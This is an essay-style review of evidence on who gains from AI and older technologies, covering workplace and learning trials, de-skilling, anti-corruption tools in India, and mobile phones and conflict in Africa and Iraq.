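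Few trials so far have given agents to people at random and compared the gains by skill. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of evidence from several fields, found that gains varied with the user in all of them. For instance, AI that writes up medical notes saved the most time for doctors who had been slow at it, narrowing the gap between doctors. But much of the review's evidence concerns tools that draft or suggest, not agents that carry out a whole job.

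*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 trial of an AI agent among 647 customer service workers at Alibaba. Workers who got the agent supervised it on the chats it was suited to and handled the rest themselves. They earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves but were paid by volume for the ones they supervised, so they had little financial reason to check the agent's work closely. How much a worker gains from an agent may therefore depend on the pay scheme as well as on skill.

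### Who judges the output, and how often it is wrong

Until 2025, the best-known evidence that AI widens the gap was a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He claimed that an AI tool had raised the number of new materials discovered at a large American company by 44%, and that the best scientists gained most because they could tell which of its suggestions were promising. MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, said they had no confidence in its data. The paper should not count as evidence, even though its claims fit the Kenyan results.

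Even without it, the remaining studies suggest a condition that separates the cases where AI narrows the gap from those where it widens it. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call this condition the "judgement burden", the expertise a person must supply to sort good AI output from bad. It depends on how much the output varies in quality and on who is responsible for checking it. The burden is heaviest for weaker users because they know less about the subject and often have less time and confidence.

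| Study | Quality of the AI's output | Who had to judge it | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | Mostly good, and no suggestion when data were thin | Support agents, with help from the tool's own limits | Weaker agents |
| Noy and Zhang, short writing tasks | Mostly good | Writers, who made few changes | Weaker writers |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, product launch | Mostly good | Consultants | Weaker consultants |
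| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, business case | Misleading | Consultants | AI users did worse on average |
| Otis and colleagues, business advice | Mixed | Business owners | Stronger businesses |
| Daniotti and colleagues, public code | Not measured | Mainly the programmers | Senior programmers |

This matches the advice model, in which poor judges gain more only when most of the advice is good. But someone other than the user can sort good output from bad. An employer can have an expert check the material first, or a developer can stop the tool from answering where it is unreliable.

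Dang and Nguyen tested the first of these in an economics course at a British university. For the second half of the course, the lecturer used AI to produce podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides, which a tutor checked against the course materials and corrected before students saw them. Students had nothing similar in the first half, or in either half the previous year. The change in marks from the previous year was 2.34 points out of 50 higher for the second half than for the first. About three quarters of that gain came from the weakest fifth of results, and the study found no significant effect on the share of students reaching the higher marks.

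This fits the idea that checking the material in advance helps weaker students, but no students in the study received unchecked material for comparison. Extra podcasts and study guides might have helped the weakest students even if nobody had checked them. Students may also have spent more time revising the half of the course that had the new materials. Leaving out the lowest marks from the year before makes the average gain less certain, but the number of results below the 60% boundary still falls.

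The condition is a good summary of the evidence so far, but no trial has tested it directly. A direct test would give weak and strong users the same AI advice, with an expert first removing the bad suggestions for some users, chosen at random. If judgement explains the gap, weak users should catch up when the expert sorts the advice and fall behind when they sort it themselves. If they fall behind in both cases, it is more likely that they lacked the money, contacts or time to use good advice.

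How easy mistakes are to notice probably matters, as well as how common they are. A beginner can see that a program has crashed, but the circular model in Ma and colleagues' study ran without crashing and appeared highly accurate. After the main task, the researchers asked the same 20 people to find errors in another analysis without using AI. More than half caught most of the mistakes that were plain from the text, but almost nobody caught those that required checking a claim against the numbers behind it.

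Aouad and colleagues prove that average output can fall when AI becomes more proficient but no more reliable. The earlier example of the user who cannot tell whether the AI has failed shows how. With an AI that did the whole task 80% of the time, that user stopped trying and averaged 82 points. Suppose a less capable AI works just as often but supplies only 50 of the 100 points. The user, whose skill supplies 10, then makes up the remaining 40 through effort, so the task reaches 100 when the AI works and 50 when it fails, an average of 90. A stronger user who notices every failure finishes the task with either AI, so the gap between the two users is 10 points with the less capable AI and 18 with the more capable one.

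## Access, motives for use and the growth of skill

In a trial, everyone in the AI group gets the same tool and usually the same task. Outside trials, people choose whether to use AI, and whether to use it to learn something or only to finish sooner. Those choices affect who benefits now and how much skill people build, and so how much capacity they will bring to the next tool.

### Who saves time with AI

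In the summer of 2026, Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 American adults, 20,275 of whom had jobs. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of these workers used AI for work at least once a month, and that a third of all workers said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The distribution is even more unequal when each hour is weighted by household income, with the 10% of workers whose saved time was worth most accounting for 68% of the total.

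Time savings rose with seniority, income and education. In households earning $100,000 or more, 54% of workers saved at least an hour a week, compared with 19% in households earning under $50,000. The education figures also allow a rough split between using AI and benefiting from it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Use AI for work at least monthly | Save an hour a week or more | Share of users who save an hour |
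|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 74% | 59% | about 80% |
| High school | 30% | 20% | about 67% |

If high school graduates were as likely to use AI as people with graduate degrees, and two thirds of users still saved an hour a week, the share of high school graduates saving that hour would rise from 20% to 49%, closing about three quarters of the gap. Most of the gap here comes from whether people use AI at all, whereas Toyama thought differences in capacity mattered more than differences in access. The calculation is weak in one respect, because it counts everyone who saves an hour equally, and educated users may save many more hours each.

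People who have access to AI and are motivated to use it may still use it little if it doesn't help much with their work. In information and technology firms, 74% of workers saved at least an hour a week with AI, compared with 20% in hospitality and service jobs. A waiter can open a free chatbot as easily as a programmer can, but has little use for one during a shift.

This also helps explain why the survey seems to contradict the workplace trials. Novices gained most in several trials, but in the survey only 25% of workers aged 18 to 24 reported saving an hour a week, compared with 39% of those aged 25 to 44. The trials compared people doing the same job, while the survey covers all jobs, and many young people work in shops and restaurants. AI could widen the gap between occupations even if it narrows the gap between workers within each one.

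Formal training may help workers save time with AI. Among AI users whose employer had formally trained them, 83% saved an hour a week, compared with 67% of other users, though employers may simply train the staff whose jobs suit AI best. Workers don't necessarily keep the time they save. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said their employer had come to expect more of them, compared with 25% in workplaces where only a few people used it.

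All these figures are people's own estimates, from an online panel that was not a random sample of the population. Other surveys ask about use differently. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly, which is compatible with 45% of workers using it monthly.

Evidence on use by country is thinner. The GitHub study by Daniotti and colleagues found large differences between countries in how much programmers used AI. Italy's ban on ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023 is more revealing, because programmers there lost access whether they wanted to or not. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 GitHub users around the time of the ban. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine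 tasks. ChatGPT appears to have been widening the gap between the two groups a little, although the study covers a short period and an early version of the tool, and some Italians probably got round the ban.

### The models nobody can buy

Developers test their most advanced models internally before releasing them, so for a time their own staff can use models that nobody outside the company can buy at any price. A developer that judged a model too dangerous to release might also keep it for internal use, which would make the gap last longer.

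Withholding a dangerous model keeps it away from people who would misuse it, but it also leaves the developer with a tool that its customers, competitors and critics don't have. The leading developers already have exceptional amounts of money, expertise and computing power. If the strongest models help the most capable users most, they would amplify these developers' capacities in a way that no survey of ordinary workers could detect. How much a developer gains depends on whether it can trust the model's work.

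### Learning or finishing sooner

The villagers Toyama describes mostly wanted to use computers for films and games. People who use a chatbot for work or study may have more serious aims, but they still choose between trying to understand a task and just getting it done.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, observed this choice in three randomised experiments. In the largest, 585 Americans did three easy fraction problems on their own and then 11 harder ones. For the harder problems, about half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each solution, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the control group.

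Most of those with access to AI said they had used it mainly to get answers.

| Use of AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no access | – | 77% | 7% |

This table doesn't show that asking for answers caused the harm or that asking for hints prevented it, because the groups may have differed from the start. People who ignored the AI (third row) had much the same experience as the control group, yet their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher, so they must have been better at fractions or keener to begin with. Three easy problems at the start were too few to reveal the difference. Some of the poor results among people who wanted answers may also reflect their initial skill or motivation. Only the comparison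 between 71% and 77% is free of this problem.

The other two experiments had similar results. In the first, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% for the control group, but the researchers had excluded people who did badly during practice, and the AI could hide poor performance. In the third, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and people who had lost access to the AI skipped 8% of questions, against 1% for the control group.

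The experiment took about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. Some participants may just have been annoyed at losing the AI. They also had little reason to learn, because they were paid a flat fee whether or not their answers were right. Asking for the answer is sensible for someone who is paid that way and doesn't expect to use fractions again.

A trial with stronger incentives had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. The students knew their performance would affect their pay. Half the sessions allowed AI, and about two thirds of the students in those sessions used it.

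On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. They had spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Some students broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains only a modest part of the gain.

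Motive seems to have mattered here too. The researchers used the chat logs to class 49% of AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 32% as having it do the work for them. The first group kept its test gains a week later and tended to write better essays unaided. The second group handed in better essays on the day, but that advantage disappeared. As in the fractions experiment, the students chose how to use the AI, so differences between the students may explain some of these results.

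Pay probably isn't the only reason the two trials had different results. Fractions are a procedure that people learn by doing, so asking for the answer removes the practice. The Middlebury students needed facts and explanations, which ChatGPT is good at supplying. Students with higher grades and entrance-test scores tended to gain more, however, so AI can amplify existing differences in ability even when it helps everyone learn.

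### Practice scores and exam scores

High marks with AI can be very misleading about what someone has learned. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed this in an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils, which Tsipursky (2026) summarises in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. Some pupils practised maths in the ordinary way, some with an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions.

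The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, pupils who had used it scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. The guided tutor avoided this harm, but although it raised practice scores by 127%, it made no significant difference to exam scores.

Adults learning on the job can lose out in a similar way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to them. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

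Programmers who had used the assistant scored 17% lower than the control group (0.74 standard deviations) and were not significantly faster. Some asked as many as 15 questions, or spent over 30% of the time allowed writing them. The control group hit more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how the group learned.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people stayed mentally involved, for example by asking for explanations or asking only about concepts, and average quiz scores were between 65% and 86%. Average scores in the other three were between 24% and 39%. The 26 AI users were spread over six patterns, so each average covers only a handful of people. All participants were also told to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to stop and study.

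The customer support agents described earlier fared better. Their AI assistant occasionally stopped working, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how they managed without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that during these outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they first got it. Tsipursky cautions that this is one type of work in one company, and that outages are weaker evidence of what people retain than a long randomised trial would be.

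One difference is what the tool left for people to do. Many times a day, a support agent reads a suggestion, decides whether to send it, and sees within a minute or so how the customer reacts. A pupil who copies a solution gets no such feedback until the exam. Tsipursky proposes much the same hypothesis, which no trial has tested directly.

### Patent lawyers with and without AI

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms to measure both the work they do with AI and what they can do without it. For three months, 90 of the lawyers could use an AI drafting assistant that Google had not yet released, while 43 worked without one. Park (2026) describes the design in detail in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper.

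The lawyers wrote parts of a patent application for an imaginary invention after about 10 days and again after about 90. Lawyers from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The lawyers with the AI assistant scored 0.34 standard deviations higher the first time and 0.38 the second. Those with under seven years' experience gained more than senior ones. So far this looks like the levelling that other studies of writing have found.

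At the end, everyone also had to correct a bad draft without AI. Patent lawyers do this for each other, looking for claims that would fail in court and words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Senior lawyers who had spent three months with the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Juniors showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that their scores spread out, with more high ones and more low ones. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in Lichtenberg's (2026) *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

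That phrase is stronger than the data justify. Only 24 juniors did the final task, and seven of them were in the control group. If scores in both groups vary by about one standard deviation, comparing 17 people with seven gives a margin of error of roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way. The trial could have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors' gain, or a loss of the same size. Seven people are also too few to show how widely juniors' scores would normally vary, so the split is uncertain too.

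About a third of each group dropped out before the final task, and nobody did that task at the start, so the trial cannot measure any one lawyer's progress. Google built the tool, paid for the study and employed six of the study's seven authors, and the firms regularly draft patents for Google. The trial did not find that beginners learn from the tool, which is presumably the result Google would have liked best.

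If the difference between juniors and seniors is real, a plausible reason is that seniors can learn from the AI's drafts by comparing them with what they would have written. When the AI phrases a claim more broadly, a senior lawyer can see what that gains and risks, while a junior may see only that both wordings are acceptable. The ability to judge the AI's output, which already determines who benefits from its advice, would then also determine who learns from it.

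But experience does not always protect skill. Yao cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After AI that helps to spot these growths came into use, the doctors found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have changed. But endoscopists get less practice at searching when AI alerts them to each growth, whereas the senior lawyers still had to read and judge whole drafts.

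### How a gap in skill can grow unseen

A tool can make people's work more equal while widening the gap in their skills, because people build skill through practice and may practise less when the tool does the work. In a hypothetical example, a junior has a skill of 10, a senior has a skill of 40, and a tool does the job at a level of 50 for anyone. A year of work without the tool would add 10 points to the junior's skill and 2 to the senior's, because the senior has less left to learn. With the tool, the junior hands over the work and gains only 2 points a year, while the senior checks the results closely and gains 3.

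| | Junior | Senior | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at the start | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Work done with the tool | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Skill after three years without the tool | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Skill after three years with the tool | 16 | 49 | 33 |

A manager who looks only at finished work would see no gap at any time in those three years. The skill gap barely grows, but the junior would have nearly closed it without the tool. Most of the harm is therefore skill the junior never gained, and a before-and-after comparison of the same people will not show it.

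Whether this matters depends on how often people have to manage without the tool. Suppose the tool fails on 10% of jobs, and both workers notice and do those jobs themselves. The average gap in their work is then 3.3 points, smaller than the 6 points that would have remained without the tool. The tool leaves the junior further behind in actual work only if it fails on more than about 18% of jobs. So for routine jobs and a very reliable tool, it may be reasonable not to worry about lost skill, just as few people worry about losing the ability to do long division.

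That reassurance holds only if juniors notice every failure, which the unaided tests suggest they may not learn to do, and if there are always seniors to turn to. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, while firms now hire fewer of the juniors who would replace them. It is a commentary, and the evidence on junior hiring is mixed, but it identifies a loss that no individual firm has much reason to prevent.

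Long-term evidence is scarce. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Their practice records do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for likely signs, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed these signs more strongly gained slightly less in the site's ratings, with a shortfall of about 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear effect among users who had reached either of two elite competitions that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these competitions, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI-like pattern were, if anything, on higher-scoring teams.

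Yao interprets the data to mean that people who let AI replace their practice don't get through the qualifying rounds, while those who do get through had used it to practise better. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit some users picking easier problems or thinking longer before they submit. The shift in practice also did not begin neatly with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, which further weakens the link to AI.

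Whether AI users across the population are developing new expertise is still an open question. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage data show people applying expertise they already have, but can't show whether they are gaining new expertise. Controlled experiments can show this, but only for small groups over short periods. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to tests they take without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

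### Designs that leave the practice to the user

The tools that harmed learning least left people to do the part they needed to practise. Bastani's guided tutor, for example, gave hints. In an advertising study that Yao describes, AI that wrote the copy made experts' advertisements worse, while AI that commented on people's own drafts improved the work of non-experts.

Chess computers are an older and more encouraging case. According to Yao, training with them raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among lower-rated players, while players at world-champion level did not improve. This narrowed the gap in players' own skill, since the ratings come from games in which computers are banned. Computers gave weaker players the strong opponent they had often lacked, but the players still had to find their own moves. The ban also gave everyone a reason to learn instead of copying.

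Ordinary chatbots have no such boundary, and a pupil with a guided tutor can usually open one in another tab. Those who most want to finish quickly are the most likely to do so. Liu and colleagues therefore doubt that tutoring modes or limits on use will be enough, and want developers to train AI to support people's long-term ability as well as to meet their immediate requests. Schools and employers can act sooner by occasionally testing people without AI, which would reveal gaps in skill that don't show in finished work and give people a reason to practise.

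## Field evidence on intention: clinics, payments and armed conflict

Toyama also argues that technology strengthens whatever the people who control it want to achieve. Trials of AI at work rarely test this, because everyone involved usually wants much the same result. Older technologies in India, Africa and Iraq provide a better test, because officials, shopkeepers and armed groups there had conflicting aims. A fair test still needs evidence of those aims that is independent of the outcomes.

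### Nurses and the time-stamp machine

In Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, the government runs small rural health centres staffed by nurse-midwives. In weekly checks in 2003, these centres were closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a later trial in which a local charity, Seva Mandir, agreed with the government to monitor attendance.

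The nurse at each of 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres had to stamp a register three times every Monday with a machine that recorded the date and time. Another 39 centres served as controls. Under rules announced in February 2006, a nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and a second such month would mean suspension. Seva Mandir kept the records, but the health administration paid the salaries and decided which absences to excuse.

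Monitoring had a large effect at first. Unannounced visits from May to October 2006 found 59% of the monitored nurses at work on Mondays, compared with 30% in the control group. From November to June, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, only about 25% of the monitored nurses were there, a lower share than in the control group.

Some nurses found a way round the machine. If it broke, a nurse did not have to stamp until she got a new one, and she could get one only if the charity's staff found her at the centre. Several machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Supervisors also accepted more and more "exempt days", when a nurse said she had duties elsewhere. The official records therefore showed no rise in unexcused absence, and few nurses lost any pay.

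Banerjee and colleagues had some evidence of the officials' intentions besides the collapse in attendance. The officials refused to share the list of exempt days that supervisors had approved. The researchers confirmed that nurses were not attending more official meetings. The extra exemptions were for fieldwork, such as surveys, that nobody could check.

The scheme failed even though the head of the district wanted it and the penalties were severe. The announced policy was a poor guide to the intentions of the health officials below him. They had to deal with the nurses' complaints, and by granting exemptions they could satisfy the nurses without openly disobeying him. Patients put little pressure on the officials either. No more people came to the centres even while the nurses' attendance was higher, perhaps because villagers had already given up on public clinics.

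### Teachers and the camera

Seva Mandir had already run a similar scheme successfully in its own village schools in the same district. Each school had one teacher, so it closed whenever the teacher was absent. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2010) report a randomised trial in which 57 teachers each received a camera with a tamper-proof clock. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

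Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work and 50 rupees for each further day. The 56 teachers in the control group earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month, about $23 at the time. Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time and those in the control group 42%.

The money seems to have mattered more than the monitoring. A teacher who could no longer reach ten days by the end of the month earned nothing extra by turning up, although the camera was still there. These teachers became much more likely to attend when a new month began, while those who had been earning the bonus showed no similar jump. Duflo and colleagues also modelled how teachers respond to pay. When they set the bonus to zero, the model predicted roughly the attendance in the control group.

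Teachers with below-average scores on a skills test had attended least, and the scheme raised their attendance to 78%, the same as that of the better teachers. Pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher after a year. The scheme may have widened the gap between pupils, because those who could already write at the start gained the most, even though they received no more extra days of teaching than the others.

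Set side by side, the two schemes show how much depended on the organisation that controlled the pay.

| | Teachers with cameras | Nurses with time stamps, one-nurse centres |
|---|---|---|
| Who kept the records | Seva Mandir | Seva Mandir |
| Who applied the pay rules | Seva Mandir | Government health administration |
| Attendance at first | 79%, against 58% in the control group | 59%, against 30% |
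| Attendance later | 72%, against 61%, after four years | 43%, against 43%, after six months |

Job security may explain part of the difference between the teachers and the nurses. The teachers had yearly contracts, and plenty of applicants were waiting for their jobs, while most of the nurses had permanent posts. But contracts are probably not the whole explanation. At 16 centres in the trial, a second nurse worked on a yearly contract, and these nurses' attendance on monitored days still fell from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007.

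J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such schemes collapse quickly if supervisors have any discretion over the penalties. That seems too strong, because Seva Mandir had some discretion too. For example, it credited teachers for days lost to a broken camera, and they could have exploited this. The difference was that Seva Mandir wanted the schools open and had been scolding absent teachers for years before it bought any cameras.

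An incentive built into a tool can therefore make up for a worker's lack of motivation, as long as someone with power over the incentive wants it to work. It may also help if the worker doesn't mind the job. Teachers with cameras taught as actively in class as those without, and many said they liked helping children learn. If they had disliked the work, the bonus might have improved their attendance and little else.

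Toyama could reply that the camera amplified the charity's intention, just as he said the booking computers amplified the railway ministry's. The evidence from the clinics suggests a practical way to predict whose intention will prevail, by asking who can grant exceptions and what they would lose by refusing.

### Smartcards and stolen wages

The state of Andhra Pradesh used a similar technology against theft by officials. India's rural employment scheme promises every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, and local officials report how much work each person has done. An official might report 150 rupees of work for someone who had earned 100, pay that person 90, and keep the other 60.

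The state began issuing smartcards that held a worker's fingerprints and bank details. Locally hired staff brought cash to the village and paid workers whose fingerprints matched. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016, *Building State Capacity*) randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts with 19 million people got the system. They compared official payment records with what households said they had received.

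After two years, only about half of the payments used smartcards, but the share of money that went missing had fallen from 30.8% to about 18%. Households earned 24% more from the scheme, while the government spent no more than before. Workers were paid six to ten days sooner. The researchers estimate that the system cost $4 million and prevented $38.5 million a year in theft.

Theft fell only among people who had smartcards, which suggests that the fingerprint check caused the fall. Payments became faster for everyone in a village that switched, with or without a card, probably because the cash now came to them.

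The share of households that got work on the scheme also rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%. Officials had been reporting work by people who did none and collecting the wages. The researchers think that once officials could no longer do this, they found it easier to provide real work to match the amounts they claimed. If so, the smartcard changed what officials did without making them more honest.

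Some local officials resisted by trying to influence who got the job of paying out cash, or by pointing to problems the system was causing for recipients in order to delay it. Senior officials pushed it through, but in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) recall that complaints reaching the state's leaders through political channels were often so negative that the leaders almost scrapped the programme. Officials who had lost income could hardly say so, and complained about inconvenience to the poor instead. The leaders could not easily tell those complaints from genuine ones, so their good intentions would not have been enough without reliable information from the villages.

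### Fingerprints at the ration shop

The same researchers then studied fingerprint checks in Jharkhand, another Indian state, where licensed shopkeepers sell subsidised grain to poor households. The government randomised the order in which 132 subdistricts received machines that checked a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, the national identity system.

The machines alone did not reduce theft. About 20% of the value that households were entitled to failed to reach them, with or without the machines. A shopkeeper could still hand over too little grain after a fingerprint had confirmed the customer's identity. With the machines, customers also made more wasted trips to the shop, and those who had not linked their ration card to an Aadhaar number lost about 10% of their benefits.

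In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send. A shopkeeper who should have sold 100 kilograms but recorded sales of only 70 would receive 70 the next month. In the first month, the value of rice and wheat sent to the shops fell by 31%. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 70% of the cut was grain that would otherwise have been stolen, and 30% was grain that would have reached people entitled to it. The share of households that received no rice or wheat rose by 10 percentage points.

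Much of the harm came from the state's decision to hold shopkeepers responsible for grain that, according to its records, they should still have had from the previous eight to ten months. Many had probably sold it illegally or let it spoil, so they had too little left for their customers. The state temporarily suspended the policy after shopkeepers and recipients complained.

The second stage is also weaker evidence than the first, because every subdistrict started it at once, with no randomised control group. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and several colleagues object that the researchers make too much of this short episode in their summary, and argue that the overall result was "pain without gain".

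### How much the governments' priorities explain

Muralidharan and colleagues think the results differed mainly because the two governments had different aims. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service for recipients, so it introduced the cards over several years, never made them compulsory and let officials override a failed fingerprint check. Jharkhand, following national policy, wanted to save money. It put machines in over 90% of shops within six months, when about 23% of recipients had not yet linked their cards, and its back-up for failed checks required a mobile phone. The researchers consider saving public money a legitimate aim and say that officials in both states wanted to avoid shutting out genuine recipients. On their account, intention here means a government's priorities and doesn't imply that anyone in charge wished to harm the poor.

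They find two other explanations less convincing. One is that the cards in Andhra Pradesh worked offline, but results in Jharkhand were no different in shops where the machines also did. The other is that Jharkhand's government is less capable, as it is usually considered to be, but it installed its system faster.

But a capable government does more than install machines quickly. Andhra Pradesh had tested its system in other districts for four years and learned from the problems. According to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, the state also has more administrative capacity than many others, which may struggle to copy what it did.

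The kind of theft differed too. In Andhra Pradesh, officials mostly claimed wages in other people's names, which a fingerprint check can prevent. Ration dealers in Jharkhand could give people less than they were owed, even after checking their fingerprints. That would explain why the machines alone achieved so little there, whatever the government wanted. The governments' priorities more convincingly explain who benefited once theft fell, since workers kept the money in Andhra Pradesh and the treasury kept it in Jharkhand. The comparison covers only two states and two quite different welfare programmes, so the researchers' judgement about the main cause remains an informed opinion.

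They expected much of the exclusion in Jharkhand to be temporary, and by 2022 over 98% of ration cards there had an Aadhaar number. But new checks can exclude people again. India Development Review's *Infrastructures of exclusion* reports that Odisha, a neighbouring state, began another round of identity checks in August 2024 and suspended rice for over two million eligible people who had not completed them.

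### Mobile phones and organised violence in Africa

The intentions of armed groups are clearer. A rebellion needs people to take risks when they could stay at home and let others fight, and scattered units to attack and retreat at the right moment. Mobile phones make both easier because leaders can keep track of their fighters and change plans immediately.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, tested whether mobile phone coverage led to more organised violence in Africa. They divided the continent into squares of 55 by 55 kilometres and compared coverage with records of violence in each. Coverage made violence significantly more likely. They argue that this happens where people already have a motive and an opportunity to fight, as the amplification thesis predicts.

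Phone companies don't choose locations at random, so squares with and without coverage may differ in other ways. The researchers therefore tried two further methods. One followed the same squares over three years, which removes the influence of constant factors such as terrain. The other used differences in coverage that come from how well countries regulate their phone markets and how much competition they allow. Well-regulated countries may be more peaceful for other reasons, but that would tend to hide an effect of phones on violence. Both methods also linked coverage to more violence.

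Some of the measured increase in violence could still be an increase in reporting. Records of violence depend heavily on press reports, and an attack is more likely to reach the press if witnesses can call someone by phone. How phones lead to violence is also uncertain. Bailard (2015) looked at this by ethnic group instead of by location and found only mixed support for the two explanations she tested.

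### Protest in bad economic times

Phones can also help people organise for peaceful ends. In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei combined data on mobile coverage and protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. To isolate the effect of phones, they relied on the slower spread of coverage in places where frequent lightning damages equipment.

They found that phones increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less income to lose by taking a day off to march. This is some of the best support for Toyama's view of intention, because the state of the economy indicates people's motives independently of whether they protested.

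But phones did more than help people act on existing grievances. Manacorda and Tesei conclude that people with phones responded more strongly both to bad economic conditions and to protest by their neighbours. Someone who joins a march after hearing by phone that others are going may not have wanted to protest beforehand. This gives some support to Fung's objection that motives form as people use the tool.

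### Iraq, where the other side had phones too

In a 2012 working paper summarised by Pierskalla and Hollenbach, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgents in Iraq carried out fewer successful attacks where mobile coverage improved. They compared how violence changed in districts where the network expanded with how it changed elsewhere over the same period.

The insurgents could use phones to coordinate, just as armed groups in Africa could. But American and Iraqi forces could listen to calls and track phones, and residents could report insurgents at less risk. Shapiro and Weidmann attribute the fall in attacks to this surveillance and to the programmes that encouraged people to inform. The network did not expand at random, so other changes in the same districts may have contributed to the fall.

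A made-up example shows how a tool can help attackers and still reduce violence. Suppose insurgents attempt 100 attacks a year and 40% succeed. Phones make planning easier, so they attempt 125. If nothing else changes, successful attacks rise from 40 to 50. If tip-offs and surveillance also lower the success rate to 28%, successful attacks fall to 35. The two effects cancel out at a success rate of 32%, so predicting whether violence will rise or fall requires estimating both.

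The results from Africa and Iraq are therefore compatible, although the studies measured violence differently and their estimates cannot be compared directly. Governments and peacekeepers in Africa could use phones in the same way, but Pierskalla and Hollenbach note that such efforts had been rare and doubt how easily they would work there. Surveillance requires equipment and trained staff, so a state with little capacity may gain less from phones than the rebels it is fighting. Tip-offs also depend on what ordinary people want, since a villager who fears the army more than the insurgents has little reason to call. It is similarly uncertain which side gains more from AI in cybercrime, because defenders can use the technology too.

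## How AI systems respond to and alter users' intentions

A phone network carries an insurgent's call as readily as an informer's. An AI model can refuse a request, and the company that provides it can watch for misuse and close accounts, so the help people get depends partly on what they want it for. This complicates the argument that AI does more for people who mean harm than for everyone else, which has four premises:

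1. AI helps with any goal equally well, good or bad.
2. People have their intentions before they get the tool.
3. Wrongdoers needed other people's help, which was hard to get, and AI removes that need.
4. Harmful users are numerous enough, or skilled enough, to matter.

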